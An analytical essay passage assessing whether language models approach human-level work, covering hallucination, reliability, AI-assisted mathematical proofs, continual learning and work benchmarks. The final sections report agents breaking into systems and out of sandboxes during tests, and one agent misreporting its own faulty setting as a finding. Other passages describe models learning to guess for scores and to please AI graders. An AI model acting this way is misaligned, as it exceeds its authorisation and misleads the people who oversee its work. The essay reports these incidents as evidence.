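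Other tests might rank the same agents differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a difference that a success rate can't show.

### Why models state falsehoods

A model that doesn't know an answer will often make one up, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a student guessing on a hard exam and traces it to two stages of the model's development. Most of the paper's authors work at OpenAI.

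The first stage is training on text. Anyone with a model that produced only true statements could use it to sort true statements from false ones, so producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting them. Sorting is possible where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. For facts like birthdays, the error rate after this training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model still produces a plausible date for those.

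Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a related result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They showed that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must make up some facts even under ideal conditions, and that the rate should differ between types of fact. No single error rate therefore describes a model, and a rate measured on obscure birthdays is almost no use for predicting errors in grammar or well-known history.

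These proofs apply only to models that have just finished learning to predict text and that answer instead of declining. A finished product can say "I don't know" or look the birthday up, and then the floor no longer applies.

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why hallucinations persist through the second stage, but not a proof that they must. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with any chance of being right beats a blank. Developers want high scores, so their models learn to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. It also reports that models tend to overestimate their chance of being right.

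Kalai and colleagues want the makers of existing tests to change the scoring. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its answer had more than a 75% chance of being right. This might not eliminate hallucination, since models could misjudge that chance. Still, the theory helps Marcus less than it seems to, because developers can change the scoring and add outside records without replacing language models.

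### Which work needs 99%

How much reliability a job needs depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an agent can attempt it at negligible cost, and someone needs half an hour to check the result and redo the task if it is wrong. The expected human time is

0.5 + (1 − p) × 4 hours

where p is the agent's success rate. At 50% this comes to 2.5 hours, at 80% to 1.3 and at 99% to about 0.5. An agent that fails one time in five already saves two-thirds of the work, and the climb from 80% to 99% saves only another 46 minutes. Programming with good tests and mathematics with a proof checker are like this, which helps explain why agents spread there first.

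Now suppose that checking takes as long as doing the task. The employer then gains only by skipping the check, which lets any mistake through. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as the task, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using. METR's list of limitations gives a similar threshold of 98% or more for work that is both critical and hard to verify. Paying invoices, setting drug doses and filing legal documents can fall into this group. In 2023, lawyers who had filed cases invented by a language model were fined $5,000, although a search of the law reports would have caught the error.

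Most office jobs contain both kinds of task, so the date when agents reach 80% reliability on long tasks is weak evidence of when an agent could do a whole job alone. METR also warns that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve the person's work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

People don't reach 99% on METR's tasks either. In the original data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, though METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Employers get dependable work from such people by having colleagues review it. Ord found that people's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than his formula predicted, and was still above 20% at 12 hours instead of about 6%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

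Safety engineers demand far more than 99% reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours in American aviation, and a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 under the strictest level of an industrial safety standard. Engineers can reach such targets by combining parts that fail independently. Three independent systems that each fail 1% of the time would all fail at once in one case in a million. Three copies of the same language model would do much worse, because repeated attempts by one model often fail on the same tasks. A developer who wants this level of safety from language models needs a checker that fails on different tasks, such as a person, a test program or a model trained quite differently.

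## Whether language models can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

An agent that could do only the kinds of task it had practised would fall short of a person, even if it never made a mistake. Many critics think language models have this limit because, in their view, the models only recombine what they have seen. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for this idea. If the critics are right, the longer time horizons METR has measured may show only that developers have trained their models on more kinds of task.

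A problem can be new because it is a bigger version of a familiar puzzle, because it follows a rule the solver has never seen, or because nobody has solved it. Critics have relied most on an experiment with bigger puzzles.

### Puzzles that grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested language models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short method solves a stack of any height, so a solver who understands it should be able to solve a taller stack, while one who has only memorised the solutions to small puzzles should not.

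The team compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard models from the same developers. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero. The team concluded that reasoning delays this failure but that both kinds of model eventually reach the same limits.

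*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month. One of its authors thanked Anthropic's model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". The paper argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them. It also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, since a long solution may consist of easy steps. It proposed accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves.

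Moving a stack of N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disc roughly doubles both the length of the written solution and the number of opportunities for error. The table is for a hypothetical model that writes each move in ten tokens and gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | About 1,300 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 | 36% |
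| 13 | 8,191 | About 82,000 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 330,000 | Practically none |

Limits on output length explain only the failures on the tallest Tower of Hanoi stacks. Models were already failing at around ten discs, where a full solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and reasoning models of the time could write several times that. But the success rate of a model that had the method exactly right and got one move in a thousand wrong would also fall, from 88% at seven discs to almost zero at thirteen. Few people would get through the 1,023 moves for ten discs on paper either. The collapse is therefore good evidence that these models could not write out a long procedure without error, but weak evidence that they did not understand it.

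### A different rule every time

In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The rules draw on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so a solver needs no specialist knowledge.

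These puzzles are hard to solve by memorising because each has its own rule and ARC Prize keeps the final test puzzles private. A model that had stored every published puzzle and its answer would still have to find the rule for each new one. Developers can partly get round this by generating thousands of similar puzzles and training a model on them, which teaches it what sort of rule to expect but not the answers.

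The best score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from about 3% to above 90% in about 16 months. Memorised answers can't explain the rise, but practice on similar puzzles could explain some of it. Chollet would discount gains that come from practice, but developers don't publish how much practice their models have had, so outsiders can't work out how large the discount should be.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the coloured grids of earlier versions with small game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all of the environments. Leading models were already doing well on the grids by March, but the best model scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that much of their skill at grids was specific to grids. Six months later, GPT-6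 Astra scored 62.7%.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test with a different harness, which lets a model use context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features control which parts of a long record the model can still see as it plays. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model.

A critic can argue that because the model's weights were identical in both tests, the OpenAI engineers who designed the software deserve credit for 37 points. On this view, a model that needs people to build it a suitable memory before it can master an unfamiliar game isn't adapting by itself. OpenAI's supporters can argue from the same fact that the model must already have been able to solve nearly everything, and that the standard harness hid this by losing information the model had worked out. They can add that taking notes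 during a game doesn't make a person less intelligent, and that customers buy the model and its software together.

The two sides could settle this by testing the same features on long tasks unrelated to ARC. The 99.9% deserves weight if the features help there too, since they would then be a general aid to memory, but very little if they help only in these games. The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, and it is already more than a hundred times the best score in March.

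### From set problems to open ones

FrontierMath, a test by Epoch AI, uses unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved about 98%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for a difference of that size.

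Somebody already knew the answer to every FrontierMath problem, but in 2026 language models began to solve well-known problems that nobody had solved before. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first somewhat famous problem settled by a language model.

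In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In OpenAI's version, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote the whole result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The effort took 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to a Guardian report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

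OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6. Understanding AI reported 706 significant results among them, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, counted 372 huge ones. Only some came with Lean proofs, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of them.

Lists of problems that AI has solved leave out its failures. AI working to a fixed budget solved two of a set of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. That 3% success rate is far too low for anyone who needs a particular problem solved by a particular date, but it still counts against the claim that models can't solve new problems at all.

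### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis, and who checked it

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of the numbers up to a million. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that its error grows little faster than √x. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

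ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no finite value. Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2.

Anthropic's first result on the Riemann hypothesis was partial. A member of staff told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026). Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, and Howlett (2026), in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*,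 warned readers not to mistake the result for one.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the full proof on November 20. He posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code on his own website, but no proof that a person could read. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today.

Lean confirms that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, but can't tell whether that statement is really the famous problem. Volunteers therefore checked both. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, sets out what they did:

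- They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result without errors.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, given the usual axioms of set theory.

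These checks don't require trusting Anthropic, which had just gone public and had an obvious interest in good news. The proof could be wrong only if several independent programs all had errors that let the same mistake through.

Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement covering a family of related functions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed the version for Dirichlet L-functions in a published log of his checks, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), but the proof does not cover every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the original problem, still listed it as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By early December the institute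 had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Levent Alpöge, a specialist, and the model Claude worked on the proof together. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics using a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge describes looking for a substitute in a long chain of "theta lifts", which are transformations from an advanced part of number theory. In his letter, quoted at length in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the work to the right starting point, and that Claude then proposed how long the chain should be and "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*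 reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The proof is strong evidence that Claude can contribute steps that nobody had found before, but much weaker evidence that it could have chosen the approach without Alpöge.

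### Recombination and invention

The proof counts against LeCun's claim that language models only retrieve what they have stored, because there was no earlier proof for Claude to retrieve. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost twelve years on an unfinished proof and released his draft on the same day. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said the two approaches are completely different.

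Aaronson (2026) mocked the critics' phrase "stochastic parrots" in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many readers took it literally that he had to add a note explaining the joke.

A critic can still say that Claude only recombined old ideas, such as Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, but mathematicians do this too. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said in March 2026 that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Making such a connection is a form of recombination. If critics include it in "recombining", their description may be accurate but does not imply that models fail on new problems; otherwise, the description does not fit this proof.

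Nobody yet knows how much new mathematics the proof contains. According to IBTimes Australia, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Specialists have commented more directly on the novelty of one of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a solution slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as finding the best one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that this one introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those that specialists had tried. This was her first impression, on the evening of the release, but her experience makes her well placed to recognise a familiar idea.

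Two companies also proved the same conjecture on the same day. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23 Anthropic released a proof that calculating the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, and that OpenAI followed later that day with a lower bound of exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, and Anthropic's is stronger because its exponent is larger. Because two companies produced proofs,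 a lucky run by a single model is a less likely explanation.

### When no program can mark the answer

The critics' best remaining reply is that all these results come from fields where a program can check whether an answer is right. Most work has no such program. A checker makes it easy to give a model practice during training, and it also helps when people use the model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which Lean will identify. If a company asks the same model for 10,000 business strategies and one is excellent, the company gains almost nothing, because somebody still has to find the excellent one.

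This limit matters for human-level AI, because many desk tasks, such as negotiating or managing staff, have no answer that a program can mark.

In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is well explained. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's release "garbled", and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that science is about why something is true and that this proof doesn't explain that, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So the models did far better on the part of the work that a program could check. But both companies had reason to publish quickly, so the writing may not be the best their models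 can do.

Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Zvi reported within a week. That is a big improvement, but a program can also measure a proof's length. Fields Medallists were starting to understand the proof by then, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. The essay also points out that mathematicians have always produced new conjectures while struggling with old ones, guided by a sense of which questions are worth asking. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

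Defector argues that AI will master purely deductive fields sooner than fields that depend on experiments. It cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, especially on a problem that physicists have not solved either. The general point is stronger, because although experiments check answers, each one takes time and money, so a model can't make 10,000 attempts overnight.

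In METR's November tests, models designed useless evaluations and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, which supports the critics. However, results in a field can become easier to check. Until recently, experts needed months to read a new proof in mathematics. Volunteers spent years translating definitions and theorems into Lean, and without that work nobody could have checked Alpöge's proof in a day. Engineers could make software easier to check in the same way by writing down precisely what a program must do. This wouldn't work where people disagree about what a good result is, as they do about a redundancy plan or a novel.

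Fiction is one of the few such areas in which users have tried the newest models with some care. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi quotes, picked an obscure detective novel that the models could not reproduce, gave them the events leading up to a scene and told them to predict what came next. She says it is very hard to get good prose from them, although they write better when she asks for a prediction instead of a story. That suggests their weakness comes partly from habits they show when asked to write. She was more impressed by Google's new Gemini models as research assistants, and said they sometimes suggested experiments she hadn't thought of. She considered GPT-6 Astra by far the best at fiction, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks called Gemini Neon "great at writing". Because there is no agreed way to mark a story, neither can show that the other is wrong, and developers can't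 easily measure whether the next model is better.

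## Whether models can learn on the job and work unsupervised

When no program can check the work, people often learn it by making mistakes that a colleague corrects. A new analyst whose first report comes back covered in comments will usually write a better one within a few months. An agent with frozen weights can keep such lessons only as text, either in its context window (the text a model can read at once) or in notes that the harness saves and reloads.

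*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. An agent may meet a new kind of task, or its task may stay the same while the world drifts, as when a tax rate goes up. The paper describes drift as the more common change for systems in use. Drift is probably also easier to handle with text, since someone can correct a line in a file, whereas a new kind of task may need skills that are hard to write down.

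### Keeping the whole record in view

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, so that the model can reread everything that has happened. If an agent adds 50,000 tokens to its record for every hour it works, it would fill a million-token window in 20 hours and produce 100 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model's launch price as $10 per million tokens of input. Because the agent rereads its record at every step, each step with a full window would cost $10 in input, before any discount for repeated text.

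Harnesses therefore summarise old material, and the summary can leave out lessons. Digitalic describes long programming sessions in which the summary drops the reason an earlier fix failed, so the agent may try it again. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its programming agent, that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and look up failed attempts and test results in older messages.

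Models also make poor use of text that does fit in their context window. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the AA-Briefcase test from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by combining several sources. An employee who had attended the meetings would already know many of those details.

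### Writing lessons down

Agents can learn from notes that can be much shorter than the records they come from. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory, where they stored what they learned from verdicts on their results and from later corrections. With Mistral Large, agents with this memory succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as an agent that could only search a fixed collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, and agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

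This is good evidence that text alone can produce lasting improvement. But the agents still failed on about three-quarters of the hard tasks, and a 2.6-fold gain could take an agent from 10% to 26% or from 35% to 91%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer.

Notes can also do harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), programming agents turn feedback into general skills, written in plain language. An agent that has repaired several bugs at the ends of lists might save a rule about checking the first and last items. If the agent uses one memory for all its work, that rule can also appear in its instructions for sorting or reformatting data, where it may interfere. The harness can test a new rule on earlier kinds of task before saving it, but not on kinds the agent hasn't met yet. Keeping a separate memory for each kind of task would limit the harm,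 but it would also stop useful lessons from carrying over to other kinds.

Some lessons are hard to convey even with examples. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried handing its own work to AI models. The group gave Claude Fable 5.1 many charts in Epoch's house style and asked for a new graphic, but the result had too much information to read easily. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

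### Changing the weights in use

Updating the weights comes closest to the way people learn, but a new lesson can damage old skills because they share the same weights. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how. It takes two numbers and computes

output = w₁ × (first number) + w₂ × (second number)

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 1, so the model correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Then a user points out that the input (1, 0) should give 3, not 1. Training on that correction raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second number is zero. The model now gets (1, 0) right, but it gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Setting w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both inputs right, but training reaches those weights only if it includes the old example as well.

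Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. For a large model, the old examples must cover a good sample of everything it can do. Developers can instead restrict how far the weights move, but this also limits how much the model learns. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this trade-off between stability and plasticity as a long-standing central problem. It also reports that models forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on material from elsewhere, which pulls them far from their earlier behaviour. This helps developers, who already rely on reinforcement learning, more than it helps in an office, where a manager may correct a mistake only once and no program scores the next attempt.

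A company that sells one model to millions of people has a further problem, because training on one customer's corrections could change what other customers get or leak that customer's secrets. The company could train a small set of extra weights for each customer and leave the main ones alone, but then it would have to either repeat its safety tests on every version or sell untested versions.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares changing an agent's context with changing its weights under one protocol, suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can improve how agents use their stored experience. A developer could then combine the two approaches by training the general skill of using notes into the weights once and keeping the facts about each customer in the notes.

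### Patel's argument and the reply

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this gap holds back the replacement of office workers more than any weakness in reasoning. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found the models "magical" but still had trouble getting ordinary human labour out of them. He thought large firms had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were too set in their ways.

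Patel thinks firms would quickly adopt a model that learned on the job, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even that model would spread slowly. In December 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but said human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

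Hassabis also lists this gap as an unsolved problem, along with memory and consistency, but he expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide, which is one to seven years earlier. Neither date is based on a measured trend, because nobody has a chart like METR's for continual learning. Patel has since moved his own forecasts earlier.

The reply to Patel is that memory files and large contexts may be enough. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points. He wrote that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done". A firm has to train every new employee, but it can copy a good memory file to 10,000 agents in a minute. Agents that learn much more slowly than people could therefore still be useful for work that thousands of people do in the same way, such as processing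 insurance claims. Copying helps less in jobs where most of the lessons concern one team and its clients.

The 2026 results support the reply on facts and procedures, which agents with notes clearly retain. On judgement, the evidence favours Patel, since Epoch's examples didn't teach Fable 5.1 what to leave out of a chart.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can deliver finished work that a client would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale built it from 240 projects done by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project has a client's brief, the files needed and the work a professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is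 the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. About eight months later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that sixfold rise may come from the test conditions. The newer agents used stronger software, including a second agent that criticised each draft, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the others had $50. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out later, so the best models would probably score higher now.

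People still have to judge agents' work. An automated judge, tuned on earlier models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. On one job, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to make an attractive picture to accompany it. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this, and operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst. Tests of open-ended work that rely on AI judges may therefore overrate the newest models most.

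The index also complicates forecasts based on METR's time horizons, because success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took humans longer. Current models finish some digital art or programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or play-test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's trend to predict when agents will be able to complete half of all freelance work.

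When the first results came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed to missing long-term memory and continual learning, according to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*. The index can't show that these caused the failures, which look more like weak judgement and clumsy use of professional software. Each project stands alone, and the designers left out work that needs contact with the client, so an agent has little chance to learn from corrections. For the same reason, a high score would not prove that an agent could hold down a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but thought its tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could automate whole professions.

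OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs. In June 2026, agents fully completed 20.6% of its tasks. Three months later, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Digitalic, but only on the part of the test that runs offline. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, had already scored 65.7% on that part, so most of the gap between 20.6% and 72.6% probably comes from differences in what the figures count. Astra improved more clearly in speed, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

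Epoch's trial of models on its own work is closer to a real job, because the models had to gather context as employees do. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to understand the experiment to notice the mistake, which takes away much of the time saved. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees.

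The developers can cite a task that is missing from the October results. Epoch removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Such scores can rise for a long time without saving anyone much work before a model takes over a whole task.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, came to a similar view after trying the model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI for intellectual work done on a computer. He told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and read public records from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales staff. He writes that the plan would have impressed him coming from a team of his MBA students. He stopped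 before any customer paid, partly because he doubted that the quality of the service would last. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would solve this. On another project, the model wrote a promising research paper that ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

### More code and few more releases

Agents are strongest at software, but even there they increase coding activity more than finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

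A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times faster while the rest stays the same. Releases then speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If k is 2.8 (a rise of 180%) and the overall factor is 1.3, s is about 36%. Even instant coding would then speed up releases by only 56%, until agents also took over tasks such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. However, 180% is the top of the range, so s could be higher. Some of the extra code may also be worth very little, which would fit the flat downloads.

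Other work shows a similar gap between test results and economic effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* noted in February 2026 that some AI models matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, soon after the test's release, while the economic effects stayed muted. This fits Patel's argument, because the missing parts of a job may be those that need knowledge of the firm. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's, because firms need time to reorganise. A study of releases can't tell these explanations apart unless it also records who or what held up each release.

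### Acting within instructions

An unsupervised worker must also know what not to do. An employer tells a new employee once that only the finance team may change payment details, and expects them to follow that rule for years. An agent has the rule only as text, which can be left out when its context is summarized, and it may apply the rule too broadly or too narrowly.

AI agents from several developers took unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably keep to what it was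 authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters.

These incidents complicate the critics' claim that language models act poorly on their own. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals and gets past obstacles nobody expected it to pass has plenty of initiative, but it lacks a sense of which goals its user would approve of. Zvi makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, saying it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, the fault comes from training against automatic scores, and more of the same training could make it worse.

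How much these incidents matter for the timelines depends on the definition of human-level AI. An agent that oversteps its orders could still pass most of the tests that Legg's examiners might set, but an employer would dismiss a person who did the same. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against human-level ability by 2028, but substantial evidence against unsupervised use by then if developers can't fix the problem.

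Anthropic's newer models break out of their assigned environment less often. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, where most tasks could be solved only by getting out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Few ordinary jobs give an agent this much reason to leave the sandbox, so the rate at work should be lower. But even at a rate of 0.1%, a firm that gives agents 10,000 jobs a day would have ten incidents a day.

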